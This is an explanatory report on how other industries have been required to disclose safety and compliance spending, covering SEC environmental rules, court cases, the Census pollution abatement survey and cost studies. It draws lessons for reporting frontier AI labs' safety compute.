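# Precedents for mandated disclosure of safety and compliance spending in other industries

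## What it means to make firms report safety spending

Mandated disclosure of safety spending means that a government requires firms to report the money, staff time or computing power they devote to preventing harm from their activities or products. Firms still decide how much to spend. Governments have applied versions of this requirement to pollution control, nuclear power and climate risk, and closely related requirements to mining and cybersecurity.

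The same demand now faces frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They say they invest in safety, but outsiders cannot check how much. Anthropic, one of these developers, conceded in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs. The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing for one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). OpenAI reported that new safety monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). The first figure is a share of research computing and the second is an overhead, so comparing them does not show which company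 does more for safety. Other industries have had this problem for half a century, and most of the difficulty starts with deciding what a firm has to count.

### Spending, conduct and outcomes

A hypothetical chemical plant makes chlorinated solvents and employs 400 people. In one year its owner spends $12 million on safety, including $8 million on a scrubber (a device that strips toxic gas from exhaust), $3 million on wages for safety staff, and $1 million on training and inspections. The $12 million is a spending metric, a reported figure for resources put in. That year, the staff miss 14 of 600 scheduled valve inspections, government inspectors issue three citations, and the board assigns oversight of chemical hazards to one of its committees. These are conduct metrics, which are reported facts about what a firm does or fails to do. Six workers are injured and two tonnes of chlorine escape.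 These are outcome metrics, which are reported figures about harm or its absence.

Safety spending, citations and injuries can move independently. A careful owner might spend $12 million, but so might one catching up after years of neglect, and a newer plant with better pipework might spend half as much and leak less. Citations depend partly on how often inspectors visit. Injuries are actual harm, so they are hard to dispute, but a plant can run for decades without an explosion while the risk of one rises.

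### How accountants would count the plant's spending

Even the $12 million is less precise than it looks, because the owner charges different kinds of spending against profit at different times. The scrubber is capital expenditure, which is spending on an asset that lasts more than a year. The owner records it on the balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes, and charges its cost against profit over time. If the scrubber lasts ten years and the owner spreads the cost evenly, the charge is $0.8 million a year. Wages, training and inspections are operating expense, which the owner charges against profit in the year it incurs them.

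In the first year, the owner spends $12 million on safety and charges $4.8 million of it against profit. In the second year, it buys no new equipment and spends $4 million, but again charges $4.8 million. Under a rule that covered only capital expenditure, the owner would report $8 million in the first year and zero in the second, even though the plant had safety staff working throughout both years.

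Now suppose the owner also replaces an old reactor vessel for $50 million. The new vessel makes more solvent per hour, and its sealed joints leak less. Its price is a joint cost, meaning that it serves both safety and production, so any split between the two depends on a rule. One common rule counts only the incremental cost, which is how much more the safer option costs than what the firm would otherwise have bought. If a vessel with the same output but ordinary joints would have cost $44 million, the safety part is $6 million.

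An accountant who counts the whole vessel will report $62 million of safety spending for the year. One who counts only the vessel's extra cost over the leakier model will report $18 million, and one who leaves out anything with a productive use will report $12 million. All three reports would be honest. The incremental figure is arguably the best measure of what safety cost the owner, but calculating it requires the price of the leakier model, which may not be available once manufacturers stop selling it.

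Computing power raises the same difficulty. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish audited breakdowns of how they use their chips. Their rule counts any work that makes models more capable as "capabilities", even if it also improves safety. Like the $12 million answer, this assigns joint costs entirely to production. The rule suits their purpose of verifying a slowdown in AI development, but it would understate safety spending for anyone with a different purpose. They also admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities work and that there are many edge cases.

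### What US securities law makes companies file

Six of the nine regimes below reach the public through company reports to investors. Five of those six run through the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which sets disclosure rules for companies that sell securities to the public. A company must file with the SEC if it lists securities on a US exchange or has sold them to the public in a registered offering. It must also file if it has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares with at least 2,000 holders, or 500 who are not "accredited" (roughly, wealthy or professional) investors. The requirement to file does not depend on how dangerous the business is, so a chemical maker owned by one family, with no public debt, files nothing with the SEC, however hazardous the chemicals it stores.

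The main filing is the annual report, Form 10-K. It describes the business, its risks, and its lawsuits, and includes management's discussion of the year's results and the financial statements. US companies that file a 10-K also file shorter quarterly reports on Form 10-Q and report certain sudden events on Form 8-K. Most foreign companies use a different annual form.

Regulation S-K covers the descriptive, mostly non-financial parts of the report, and Regulation S-X covers the financial statements, including the notes that explain and break down the figures. An independent accounting firm audits the statements and notes and gives an opinion on whether they are fair in all material respects. It reads the descriptive parts for inconsistencies with the statements but gives no opinion on them, although the chief executive and chief financial officer certify the whole report.

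Ordinarily, the company would include the plant's $8 million scrubber in its total for property, plant and equipment, which is audited but doesn't show the scrubber separately. A Regulation S-K item on safety equipment would require the company to disclose the figure without requiring an audit. A required note under Regulation S-X would make the company disclose the figure, have it audited, and keep records good enough for an auditor to trace. The SEC used both regulations in its 2024 climate rule. According to the SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), the agency put board oversight and greenhouse gas emissions into a new part of Regulation S-K, and the costs of severe weather into a new article of Regulation S-X.

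### The materiality test

Much of this disclosure depends on materiality. In US securities law, a fact is material if it is substantially likely to matter to a reasonable investor. The Supreme Court set this test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). National Industries had bought about a third of TSC's voting shares and then proposed to acquire TSC's assets. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued, claiming that the papers sent to shareholders before the vote left out facts about National's influence over TSC. The appeals court had counted as material anything that a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important. The Supreme Court found this standard too low and required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the omitted fact important in deciding how to vote. The Court also described a material fact as one that a reasonable shareholder would be substantially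 likely to see as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available.

Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion warned against burying shareholders in trivia, and the SEC's current leadership relies on that warning. The agency's chair cited the case when he ordered a review of all of Regulation S-K, which he believes now leads companies to disclose a great deal that no reasonable investor needs (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*).

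*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the materiality test from shareholder votes to the buying and selling of shares. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was, and shareholders who sold in the meantime sued. The Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on balancing its probability against its magnitude for the company, so even an unlikely event can be material if its effect would be large enough.

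Under this test, an investor could read about a hazard and find no figure for what the company spends to control it. If the chemical plant belongs to a group that earns $900 million a year, the $4.8 million that safety costs it in annual profit is about 0.5% of the group's earnings. Accountants often take 5% as a starting point for materiality, though SEC staff warned them in 1999 not to rely on that rule of thumb alone. On most views, the plant's safety budget would be immaterial, while a 1% yearly chance of an explosion costing $3 billion might well be material. People who live next to the plant may care a good deal about its safety spending, but the test does not take them into account, and whether securities disclosure should serve them at all is disputed.

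Materiality alone also creates no duty to disclose. The Court said in *Basic* that silence is not legally misleading unless there is a duty to disclose, and that duty usually comes from a specific item in the rules. Two catch-all provisions, Rule 408 and Rule 12b-20, also require a company to add any material information needed to keep its required statements from being misleading. Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) notes that these provisions would still apply to climate matters without the climate rule. But they address misleading omissions and would rarely produce a figure that readers could compare across companies. A comparable figure requires an item that specifies it, and Congress or the SEC can require that figure whether or not it is material, as Congress did for mine safety.

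### Who receives the report

Anyone can read a company's reports to investors, including its competitors, so companies have a reason to resist detail and to describe what they do disclose in general terms. But many people can also check these reports. Auditors test whatever is in the financial statements, SEC staff must review each listed company's filings at least once every three years, and shareholders can sue over false statements that cost them money.

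A firm can give a regulator plans and costs it would never publish in a 10-K, because US freedom of information law lets federal agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The regulator may also have engineers who know what the work should cost, the power to inspect, and a licence it can threaten to revoke. But the public has to trust that the regulator is using these advantages. AI disclosure seems to be moving toward this kind of private reporting. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes both voluntary commitments and recent laws as increasingly concerned with information that is shared privately.

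Confidentiality is strictest at a statistical agency. The US Census Bureau can compel businesses to answer its surveys, but federal law bars it from publishing anything that identifies a respondent and from passing the answers to other agencies for enforcement. Because plant managers can report a poor year without fear that an inspector will see it, the Bureau can ask very detailed questions. The checking is lighter, mostly comparing answers with earlier years and similar plants and querying unusual ones, and nobody outside the agency sees what a particular company spent. Where an industry has only a few firms, even the totals can reveal what one of them spent, so the Bureau withholds those too.

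### The nine regimes

The table gives the year each regime began, which in some cases is earlier than the first reports. It includes two rows on research and development because firms have long had to separate that spending from their other costs, which is much the same task as separating out safety spending. The mining and cybersecurity rows don't focus on spending and are included for comparison.

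Several of the SEC rows may change. Ideas raised for the Regulation S-K review include simplifying the cybersecurity item and removing mine safety data from the quarterly report, according to the law firm BCLP. In April 2026, five financial trade associations asked the SEC to rescind or sharply narrow the cybersecurity rule (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), a November proposal to amend parts of Regulation S-K, would leave the environmental, mining and cybersecurity items unchanged. The climate rule is in the weakest position because the SEC has proposed to withdraw it entirely. Public pension managers objected to the withdrawal in a letter (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*).

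| Regime | Year | What firms report | To whom | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US business survey of research and development | 1953 | Research spending, by type and source of funds | Statistical agencies | In force |
| Environmental spending in SEC filings | 1973 | Material capital expenditure on pollution control | Investors | In force |
| US pollution abatement survey | 1973 | Plants' capital and operating costs of pollution control | Statistical agency | Ended; last survey covered 2005 |
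| Research and development in US company accounts | 1974 | Total research and development expense for the year | Investors | In force |
| US nuclear decommissioning funds | 1988 | Money set aside to dismantle reactors, against the amount required | Regulator | In force |
| Mine safety in SEC filings | 2010 | Citations, orders, proposed penalties and deaths | Investors | In force |
| EU Taxonomy | 2020 | Green shares of turnover, capital expenditure and operating expense | Investors | In force; since simplified |
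| SEC cybersecurity rule | 2023 | Risk management, oversight and material incidents | Investors | In force |
| SEC climate rule | 2024 | Severe-weather costs, spending on climate targets, emissions | Investors | Never took effect; SEC proposed withdrawal in 2026 |

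## Environmental capital spending in SEC filings since the 1970s

Item 101 of Regulation S-K, which governs how a company describes its business, contains the oldest of the investor rules in the table. A company must disclose the material effects that complying with environmental rules may have on its capital expenditure, earnings and competitive position. It must also estimate its capital expenditure on environmental control facilities, such as a chemical plant's scrubber. The environmental groups whose campaign led to the rule had asked mainly for information about pollution rather than spending.

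### From a petition about pollution to a rule about spending

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires US federal agencies to consider the environment in their decisions and to apply their own laws in line with its aims "to the fullest extent possible". In June 1971 the Project for Corporate Responsibility and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental law group, petitioned the SEC. They argued that NEPA required the agency to look beyond financial matters and make companies disclose their environmental effects, so that investors could make socially responsible choices.

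The SEC replied a month later that its existing rules already covered environmental laws that might require significant capital outlays or materially affect earnings. NRDC and two other groups then sued. *Environmental Disclosure Rules* (1979), an article in the Environmental Law Reporter, lists what they wanted a company to report for each major activity or product:

- the pollution or damage to natural resources that resulted, in numbers where feasible
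- how far existing technology could reduce it, and what the alternatives would cost
- the prospects for better technology
- current and projected spending on reducing it
- the legal requirements that applied, including permits and outstanding orders
- pending or threatened proceedings over the company's compliance

The list mixes all three kinds of metric: outcomes (pollution), spending (money for reducing pollution), and evidence of conduct (proceedings over compliance).

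Today's rule originated in a release that the SEC issued in May 1973. It required companies to disclose the material effects of environmental compliance on capital expenditures, earnings and competitive position, but not how much they polluted. Companies also had to disclose environmental proceedings brought by government authorities, whatever the amount at stake.

### NRDC v. SEC

The federal district court in Washington ruled against the SEC twice. In 1974 it ruled on procedural grounds, finding that the SEC had not given the public adequate notice that the 1973 release was meant to meet its duties under NEPA, and had not properly explained the purpose of its rules. The court sent the matter back to the agency.

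The SEC opened a lengthy proceeding in 1975, in which participants asked for disclosure on more than 100 topics. The agency answered, in a passage quoted in Stach's *Disclosing Expenses and Liabilities under the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* (1994), that a document covering every suggestion would contain excessive and possibly confusing detail, and that serving a small group of investors would probably cost shareholders as a whole more than it was worth. The SEC concluded that the securities laws limited it to economic information. It refused to require disclosure of environmental effects, general environmental policy, or all capital expenditure for environmental purposes. But it did agree to one addition, which became final in May 1976 and required companies to estimate their material capital expenditure on pollution control facilities for the current year, the next year, and any later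 years that were material.

The SEC added environmental spending to its disclosure rules because that spending affected profit. The agency did not use the figure to measure how well a company protected the environment, which probably explains much of what the rule leaves out.

NRDC won in court again in 1977. The district court held that the SEC had to consider the alternatives to the fullest extent possible and had not done so, although NEPA did not force it to adopt broad environmental disclosure. The court also found that too little evidence supported the SEC's weighing of costs and benefits. It ordered more rulemaking but did not require the SEC to adopt NRDC's proposals.

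The appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit reversed that decision in April 1979. The judges reasoned that Congress had given the SEC wide discretion over disclosure and that NEPA did not require any particular disclosure rule. They found that the agency had considered the alternatives carefully enough. The SEC had judged that NRDC's proposals would cost a lot and that the benefit to investors was uncertain, partly because of the volume of material. It had no firm data for this, but the court accepted it as a policy judgment that Congress had entrusted to the agency. *Environmental Disclosure Rules* criticized the judges for quickly dismissing a narrower option, limited disclosure for shareholder votes, although the SEC's own proceeding had turned up explicit shareholder interest in it.

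### The U.S. Steel settlement

The ruling left the SEC free to ask for more disclosure. About five months later, on September 27, 1979, it issued an order finding that U.S. Steel's reports for 1973 to 1977 had failed to meet its environmental disclosure requirements. The company's officers and directors had known about its pollution problems since at least 1971 and had made several estimates of what environmental regulation would cost. According to the SEC, U.S. Steel had an active policy of resisting requirements it thought unreasonable and of minimizing and delaying capital expenditure on pollution controls, despite the risk of heavy penalties. Its reports included some compliance costs but omitted material future capital expenditure.

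Under its settlement, U.S. Steel had to carry out a study estimating the total potential cost of bringing its facilities into compliance, including penalties for non-compliance, and give the results to the SEC and its board. The board had to review the company's past disclosures and set up procedures to ensure that future disclosures were complete and timely. The company also had to tell shareholders and prospective investors about the order.

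On the same day, the SEC issued an interpretive release that extended its reasoning to all companies. A company now had to say if it expected to need material capital expenditure beyond what it had already authorized and disclosed. If it reasonably expected costs in a later year to be materially higher than in the next two years, it might have to estimate those costs and publish the estimate. Companies still did not have to publish their environmental policies, but a company whose policy was reasonably likely to bring substantial penalties might have to disclose the likelihood and size of those penalties.

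The U.S. Steel case showed that a company can report modest spending because it is putting off the work, which is a weakness of any spending metric. The SEC therefore asked for the cost of reaching compliance as well as the money already committed. That cost can be estimated only if there is a standard to measure against. U.S. Steel could estimate it because the Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act set requirements that its mills did not meet.

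### What Item 101 requires now

The SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020) expanded the item from the effects of environmental laws to those of all material government regulations. Companies must therefore also disclose any material effects that rules on matters such as product safety or data protection have on their capital expenditure. However, the item expressly requires an estimate of spending only for environmental control facilities.

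That estimate must cover the current fiscal year and "any other material subsequent period". A company whose fiscal year ends in December files its 2026 report in early 2027, so the current year is 2027 and the figure is a forecast. Before 2020, the estimate also had to cover the following fiscal year, which a company may now omit if it does not consider that period material. The item does not expressly require a company to report what it spent the previous year, so readers often cannot check an old forecast against actual spending.

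Materiality is the main limit on disclosure. A company has to discuss the effects of regulation only to the extent that they are material to an understanding of its business as a whole. A group that earns $900 million a year would probably leave out an $8 million scrubber at a chemical plant it owns. But if the plant were a separate listed company with a capital budget of $20 million, the scrubber would take up 40% of that budget, and leaving it out would be hard to defend.

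Item 101 also does not define an environmental control facility or provide a method for dividing joint costs, a problem that the Census Bureau's pollution survey addressed with detailed instructions. Stach cites a 1993 press report that Chevron would spend $950 million at two California refineries to make the cleaner gasoline required by the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. This spending was clearly an effect of compliance, but the new equipment would make a product that Chevron sells, so careful accountants could disagree about how much of the spending was for environmental control.

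It is also unclear whether Item 101 covers cleanup costs. Archer, McMahon and Crough (1990), in *SEC Reporting of Environmental Liabilities*, point out that a company paying for past contamination under Superfund, the federal law on hazardous waste sites, may not technically be spending money to "comply" with an environmental law. Two other items fill part of the gap. Item 103 covers legal proceedings, and Item 303, which governs management's discussion of results, covers known uncertainties that could have a material effect. Companies must report under both in their quarterly filings and the 10-K, but the Item 101 disclosure is only annual.

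### A real disclosure

The resulting figures can be selective, as company filings for 2003 show. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, read the annual and quarterly reports of 20 electric utilities with high carbon dioxide emissions. GAO's *Environmental Disclosure* (2004) reports that one of them disclosed a $21 million plan for 2004 to 2010 to cut or offset its greenhouse gas emissions.

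The plan averages $3 million a year over those seven years. The total covers both reductions and offsets, which can mean paying for cuts elsewhere, so it doesn't show how much the company would invest in its own power stations. It also extends well beyond the two years that Item 101 specified at the time. Because the projects were voluntary, the figure was not a cost of complying with any law, and Item 101 probably did not require the company to disclose it.

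Nineteen of the 20 utilities discussed the possible impact of greenhouse gas controls and generally indicated that it could be material, but none put a dollar value on it. They cited uncertainty about future rules. SEC officials told GAO that companies did not necessarily have to disclose such impacts because federal controls did not look imminent.

In the 1990s, when the Clean Air Act Amendments were new, officials had expected more of companies. Elliott, Morley and Pitt (1995), in *A Practical Guide to Writing Environmental Disclosures*, describe an official view that companies know what the best technology costs and can usually estimate the worst case before the detailed regulations exist. They also warn that a company that gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cost figures for a control technology will struggle to tell investors that the same costs are too speculative to quantify.

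### How many companies comply

The most quoted figures on compliance concern legal proceedings, not spending. EPOnline's *Study* (2009) reports two of them, one from Andrea Romi, an accounting researcher at the University of Arkansas, and one from EPA. Both measure compliance with a part of Item 103 that then required companies to disclose proceedings in which a government authority might impose sanctions of $100,000 or more. A third comes from a survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse. Elliott and colleagues cite the survey, and ISHN's *Toxic problems?* (2004) gives its sample size. GAO's review describes the other studies in the table.

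| Study | Sample | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, 1998 | Unpublished | Item 103, sanctions of $100,000 or more | 74% did not disclose |
| Romi, 2009 | 309 companies, 1996–2005 | Item 103, sanctions of $100,000 or more | 72% did not disclose |
| Price Waterhouse, 1992 | 523 companies | Known environmental problems in financial reports | 62% left them out |
| Freedman, Jaggi and Stagliano, 2004 | 38 coal-burning utilities, filings for 1990 | Estimated cost of complying with the Clean Air Act Amendments | 22 gave an estimate, 16 did not |
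| Repetto and Austin, 2000 | 13 pulp and paper companies | Mainly Item 303, known risks | Disclosure incomplete |
| Stanny, 1998 | 199 large companies, 1991–1993 | Cleanup liabilities in financial reports | More companies reported them after new SEC guidance |

EPA's 74% figure is less reliable than its fame suggests. It appears to come from one of two EPA-sponsored studies that the agency never published because it doubted the methods. When EPA officials rechecked one of the two, they found that companies had often disclosed information the contractor had marked as missing. Some had disclosed it before the period the contractor searched, and in other cases the search terms were too narrow. GAO excluded both studies. Romi's 72% is close to EPA's figure, but the agreement means little if EPA's figure is wrong. Item 103 also excused companies that reasonably expected a sanction below the threshold,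 so a company that later received a large sanction had not necessarily broken the rule by failing to disclose earlier.

The utility study by Freedman and colleagues comes closest to testing Item 101, and 16 of its companies (42%) gave no estimate. But Congress had passed the amendments only in late 1990, and their first phase for power plants did not begin until 1995. Some of the 16 may not have had a reliable number yet, or have expected most of the spending to fall outside the two years Item 101 covered.

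GAO found 27 studies of environmental disclosure from 1995 to 2003 and kept 15, all of which it thought had serious limitations. Nine of the 15 tried to judge whether companies met the SEC's requirements, and most concluded that the companies did not. But all nine used criteria that went beyond the requirements or rested on the researchers' own reading of them. *Coming Clean*, Repetto and Austin's pulp and paper study for the World Resources Institute, was among those GAO criticized for this.

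Better research methods could not easily fix the problem behind these flaws. When a 10-K contains no figure, GAO explained, the company may have no environmental liability, may have judged it immaterial, or may be breaking the rule. Only someone with access to the company's records can tell which. Patten and Freedman (2008), in *The GAO investigation of corporate environmental disclosure*, called GAO's review "an opportunity missed". Both had a personal interest in the review, since GAO had consulted them as experts and had criticized five studies that Freedman co-wrote.

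The SEC could ask to see company records, but it rarely pursued problems with environmental disclosure. Its staff reviewed between 8% and 20% of annual reports each year from 1999 to 2003 and kept no database of the problems they raised. GAO could identify only four enforcement actions over environmental disclosure since 1977, and none had started with the staff who review filings. For a time EPA sent the SEC enforcement data every quarter, but the data listed individual facilities, and SEC reviewers could not easily tell which parent company owned each one. After GAO's report, the SEC began publishing its comment letters to companies, and Compliance Week reported a year later that the SEC had carried out GAO's recommendations on tracking disclosures.

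### Fifty years of the rule

Item 101 gives investors some protection against surprise, because a company that expects to spend heavily on pollution control is supposed to tell them beforehand. Since the U.S. Steel case, a company also cannot safely present delayed spending as a saving. Two of the studies GAO reviewed linked increases in environmental disclosure to new official guidance, which suggests that companies disclose more when regulators specify what they require.

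Item 101 has produced poor data on safety spending. Each company decides what counts as a control facility, whether the amount is material and how far ahead to look, and no auditor gives an opinion on the resulting figures. Adding them up or ranking companies by them would mean little. Item 103 has a fixed dollar threshold, which let outsiders check filings, though imperfectly, against government records of sanctions. They could not check Item 101 disclosures in this way because it has no threshold and the Census Bureau kept individual plants' reports of pollution control spending confidential.

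There is also little evidence that the rule changed how much companies spent. None of the 15 studies that GAO kept set out to test this. Reporting companies and financial analysts told GAO that companies comply with environmental law because of regulation and market forces, not SEC disclosure. Companies that dislike disclosure have a reason to say this, but the claim is plausible, since a company that must by law install a scrubber will do so whether or not its 10-K mentions the cost.

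Item 101 falls within the review of Regulation S-K that SEC chair Paul Atkins ordered in 2026. BCLP gives April 13 as the deadline for comments. The SEC's 2026 climate proposal would withdraw Items 1500 to 1508 but not Item 101, so companies would still have to disclose the material costs of complying with climate regulations. Atkins objects mainly to immaterial disclosure, and companies must disclose the estimate of environmental capital spending only when it is material, so it is probably a less obvious target than items they must report regardless of size.

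## The US survey that separated pollution control from production spending

The US Census Bureau began its Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) survey in 1973. It gave plants definitions, worked examples and a rule for dividing joint costs, all of which Item 101 lacks. Economists and engineers later tested whether the plants' answers matched the actual cost of pollution control.

### Who answered, and for how long

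The Bureau surveyed individual plants, not companies. For the 2005 round, it sampled 20,378 manufacturing plants with at least 20 employees, leaving out clothing makers because they spent so little on pollution control. The Bureau expected the form to take about eight hours. The law required all the sampled plants to respond, but roughly 75% did. Smaller plants, which most rounds left out, accounted for an estimated 3% of manufacturers' environmental spending in 1999, according to Becker and Shadbegian (2007), in *Issues and Challenges in Measuring Environmental Expenditures by U.S. Manufacturing*.

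The survey ran every year from 1973 to 1994 except 1987, and then the Bureau dropped it to save money. A companion series on national spending also ended with the 1994 data. In that series, total US spending on pollution control in 1994 was $122 billion, or 1.76% of GDP, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Protection* (1997).

EPA used the survey to estimate the cost of its regulations and paid for another round covering 1999. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that must approve federal surveys, doubted that plants could give meaningful answers and cleared the survey for that year only. The 1999 form also defined pollution abatement and operating costs differently, so the results could not extend the earlier series. After a long redesign, OMB approved rounds for 2005 to 2007, but only the 2005 round took place. EPA's web page on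 the survey's history, *Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures*, attributes this to limited resources and the cost to both agencies.

### What plants had to report

The 2005 form had separate sections for capital expenditure and operating costs. In each, a plant gave a total and divided it among four activities: treatment and capture, prevention, recycling, and disposal. Treatment and capture means dealing with pollution after the production process has generated it, usually with end-of-line equipment such as a scrubber or a baghouse (a large fabric filter for dust). Prevention means changing the process so that it generates less pollution, for example by sealing leaks or switching to a cleaner raw material.

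The plant then estimated what percentage of each total went to air, water and solid waste. It also broke its operating costs into wages and benefits, energy, materials, contract work, and depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment it already owned. The U.S. Census Bureau published these national estimates for 2005:

| | Capital expenditure ($ billion) | Operating costs ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
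| **Total** | **5.9** | **20.7** |
| Treatment and capture | 3.1 | 10.8 |
| Prevention | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Recycling | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Disposal | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| Air | 3.9 | 8.6 |
| Water | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| Solid waste | 0.7 | 5.3 |

Pollution control took up about 4.6% of manufacturers' new capital spending, but almost 16% among makers of petroleum and coal products. Operating costs for pollution control were about 0.4% of the value of the goods manufacturers shipped. Adding the capital and operating totals over several years counts some spending twice, because the operating figure includes $2.8 billion of depreciation on equipment that plants had already reported as capital expenditure when they bought it. Excluding that depreciation, cash spending for 2005 was about $23.7 billion.

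When a plant gave a total without a breakdown, the Bureau estimated the parts from industry averages.

The totals did not include four other items on the form: permits and fees, site cleanup, product redesign, and "cost offsets", meaning money that the plant recovered through its pollution control. Product redesign covered changes that make a product less polluting to use. It therefore included an oil company's spending on cleaner gasoline, which is hard to classify under Item 101. The survey excluded fines, research and development, and spending on workers' health and safety.

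### What would the plant have spent otherwise?

Two rules determined how much of a purchase a plant reported. The plant counted spending only if its main purpose was to reduce pollution, and it reported only the incremental cost. Both rules depend on what the plant would have spent if it had not been trying to reduce pollution.

Pollution control spending is often easy to separate from production spending when the equipment is at the end of the line. The *2005 Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) Survey Guidelines* (2006), which the Bureau sent out with the form, describe a plant that spends $8 million on equipment for the exhaust of an industrial dryer. Of this, $1.8 million buys a device that separates the dried material from the air. The plant would need that device regardless of environmental law, so it doesn't report the cost. It reports the other $6.2 million, which buys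 a dust collector and a stack installed to meet air standards.

When a plant changes its process or inputs to reduce pollution, it has to compare its costs with what it would have spent without the change. In another example from the guidelines, a plant switches from oil-based to water-based solvents. Its wage bill rises from $100,000 to $125,000 and its solvent bill from $10,000 to $15,000, so it reports the $30,000 increase. The calculation is simple because the plant knows its costs with the old solvents, but a plant that has used the cleaner process for 20 years may have no record of those costs.

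The purpose of spending can be just as hard to establish. *Redesign of the 2005 Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditure Survey* (Gallaher, Morgan and Shadbegian, 2008) describes a manufacturer that had upgraded its spray guns. The new guns were more accurate, so they used less coating and released fewer fumes. The staff filling in the form could not tell whether the company had upgraded to save money or to cut emissions. Corporate headquarters usually made such decisions, but the survey went to the plant.

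The baseline was also open to interpretation. Without environmental regulation, a firm might still control some pollution to avoid lawsuits or stay on good terms with its neighbors. The 2005 guidelines counted voluntary measures as well as legally required ones, so respondents had to imagine their plant with no environmental aims. Measuring the cost of regulation would require a baseline that includes the voluntary measures.

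### A cleaner furnace, priced three ways

A hypothetical glass plant needs a new furnace. A standard model costs $8 million, but the plant pays $10 million for one that melts the same amount of glass and emits less nitrogen oxide. The cleaner furnace also uses $150,000 less gas a year. Either model would last ten years.

At full cost, the plant would report $10 million of spending on pollution control, although it would have spent $8 million of that on any furnace. The incremental cost is the other $2 million. The furnace saves $1.5 million of gas over ten years, so the incremental cost net of savings is $0.5 million. The net cost is higher if the plant discounts future savings. At 7% a year, they are worth about $1.05 million today, which makes the net cost about $0.95 million.

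PACE used the incremental cost. The plant would report $2 million as capital expenditure on prevention and enter each year's $150,000 saving separately as a cost offset. Separating the two was sensible because readers could then subtract the savings or ignore them.

Because the test depends on purpose, the amount a plant reports can change with the price of gas. Suppose the price doubles before the plant chooses its furnace. The savings are now $300,000 a year, worth about $2.1 million at the same discount rate, which is more than the cleaner furnace's extra cost of $2 million. A plant that cared only about profit would buy the cleaner furnace, so under the guidelines the plant should probably report nothing. Its reported spending would fall from $2 million to zero, even though the furnace and its emissions were the same.

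If the old furnace could have run for another five years and the plant replaced it only because of a new emissions limit, the plant could argue for reporting most of the $10 million, since it would otherwise have bought nothing this year. The guidelines don't clearly settle this case. Their general rule allows only incremental costs, but in one example a plant reports what it paid for a cleaner technology and limits only the energy and labor costs to the increment.

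### Do reported costs match true costs?

Even a perfectly completed form could misstate the cost of pollution control, because some costs and savings don't appear in spending records. Environmental rules can take up managers' time, make production less flexible, or lead a firm to keep an old plant running because new ones face stricter standards. A plant that shuts down a production line to install pollution controls can also save money by carrying out other upgrades during the same stoppage.

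Two 2001 studies tried to measure the combined effect and reached very different answers. Joshi, Krishnan and Lave (2001), in *Estimating the Hidden Costs of Environmental Regulation*, used data from 55 steel mills and then interviewed corporate managers and plant accountants. They found that when a mill's visible environmental costs were $1 higher, its total costs were $10 to $11 higher. They interpreted the other $9 to $10 as environmental costs hidden in other accounts.

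Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2001), in *The Cost of Environmental Protection*, used Census data on plants in 11 industries, including their PACE answers. The 1999 working paper behind the article sets out the method. In simplified form, the model is

production cost = G(output, input prices, plant, year) + α × reported environmental cost

where production cost excludes the reported environmental cost, and G is a flexible function that the economists fitted to the data. If α is zero, an extra reported dollar raises the plant's total costs by exactly one dollar. A positive α means hidden costs, and a negative one means unrecorded savings. The total effect of a reported dollar is therefore 1 + α.

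The economists estimated α in two ways. Their preferred version, a fixed-effects model, gave each plant its own baseline, so that the estimate came from changes within the same plant over time. The other pooled all the plants and relied largely on differences between them. For the four industries that spent most on pollution control, an extra reported dollar raised total costs by these amounts:

| Industry | Same plant over time | Plants pooled |
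|---|---|---|
| Pulp and paper | $0.38 | $0.92 |
| Plastics | $1.38 | $0.87 |
| Petroleum | $1.59 | $2.56 |
| Steel | $0.93 | $2.98 |
| Weighted average | $0.73 | $1.57 |

In the first column, only the pulp and paper figure differs from $1 by more than chance would easily explain. In the second column, the petroleum, steel and average figures differ by that much, and all three suggest hidden costs.

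Much of the disagreement thus comes from the choice of comparison. An old, badly managed or badly located mill may spend heavily on pollution control and on everything else, so comparing it with other mills can make its general inefficiency look like an effect of environmental rules. Gray and Shadbegian (1995) found the same pattern in *Pollution Abatement Costs, Regulation, and Plant-Level Productivity*. An extra dollar of abatement cost was associated with $3.28 of lost productivity at steel mills and $1.74 at paper mills, but only in comparisons between plants.

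Comparing mills brings the steel figure to about $3, still far from $10. The form of the equation may explain part of the remaining gap. Morgenstern and colleagues describe an earlier version of the steel study in which a 1% rise in environmental costs went with a 0.3% rise in total costs. If environmental costs are 3% of a mill's total, each extra dollar of them goes with a $10 rise in total costs (0.3 ÷ 0.03). If they are 1%, the same equation implies $30. Assuming a constant percentage effect therefore makes hidden costs per dollar largest at the plants where reported environmental costs are the smallest share of the total, which Morgenstern and colleagues considered implausible.

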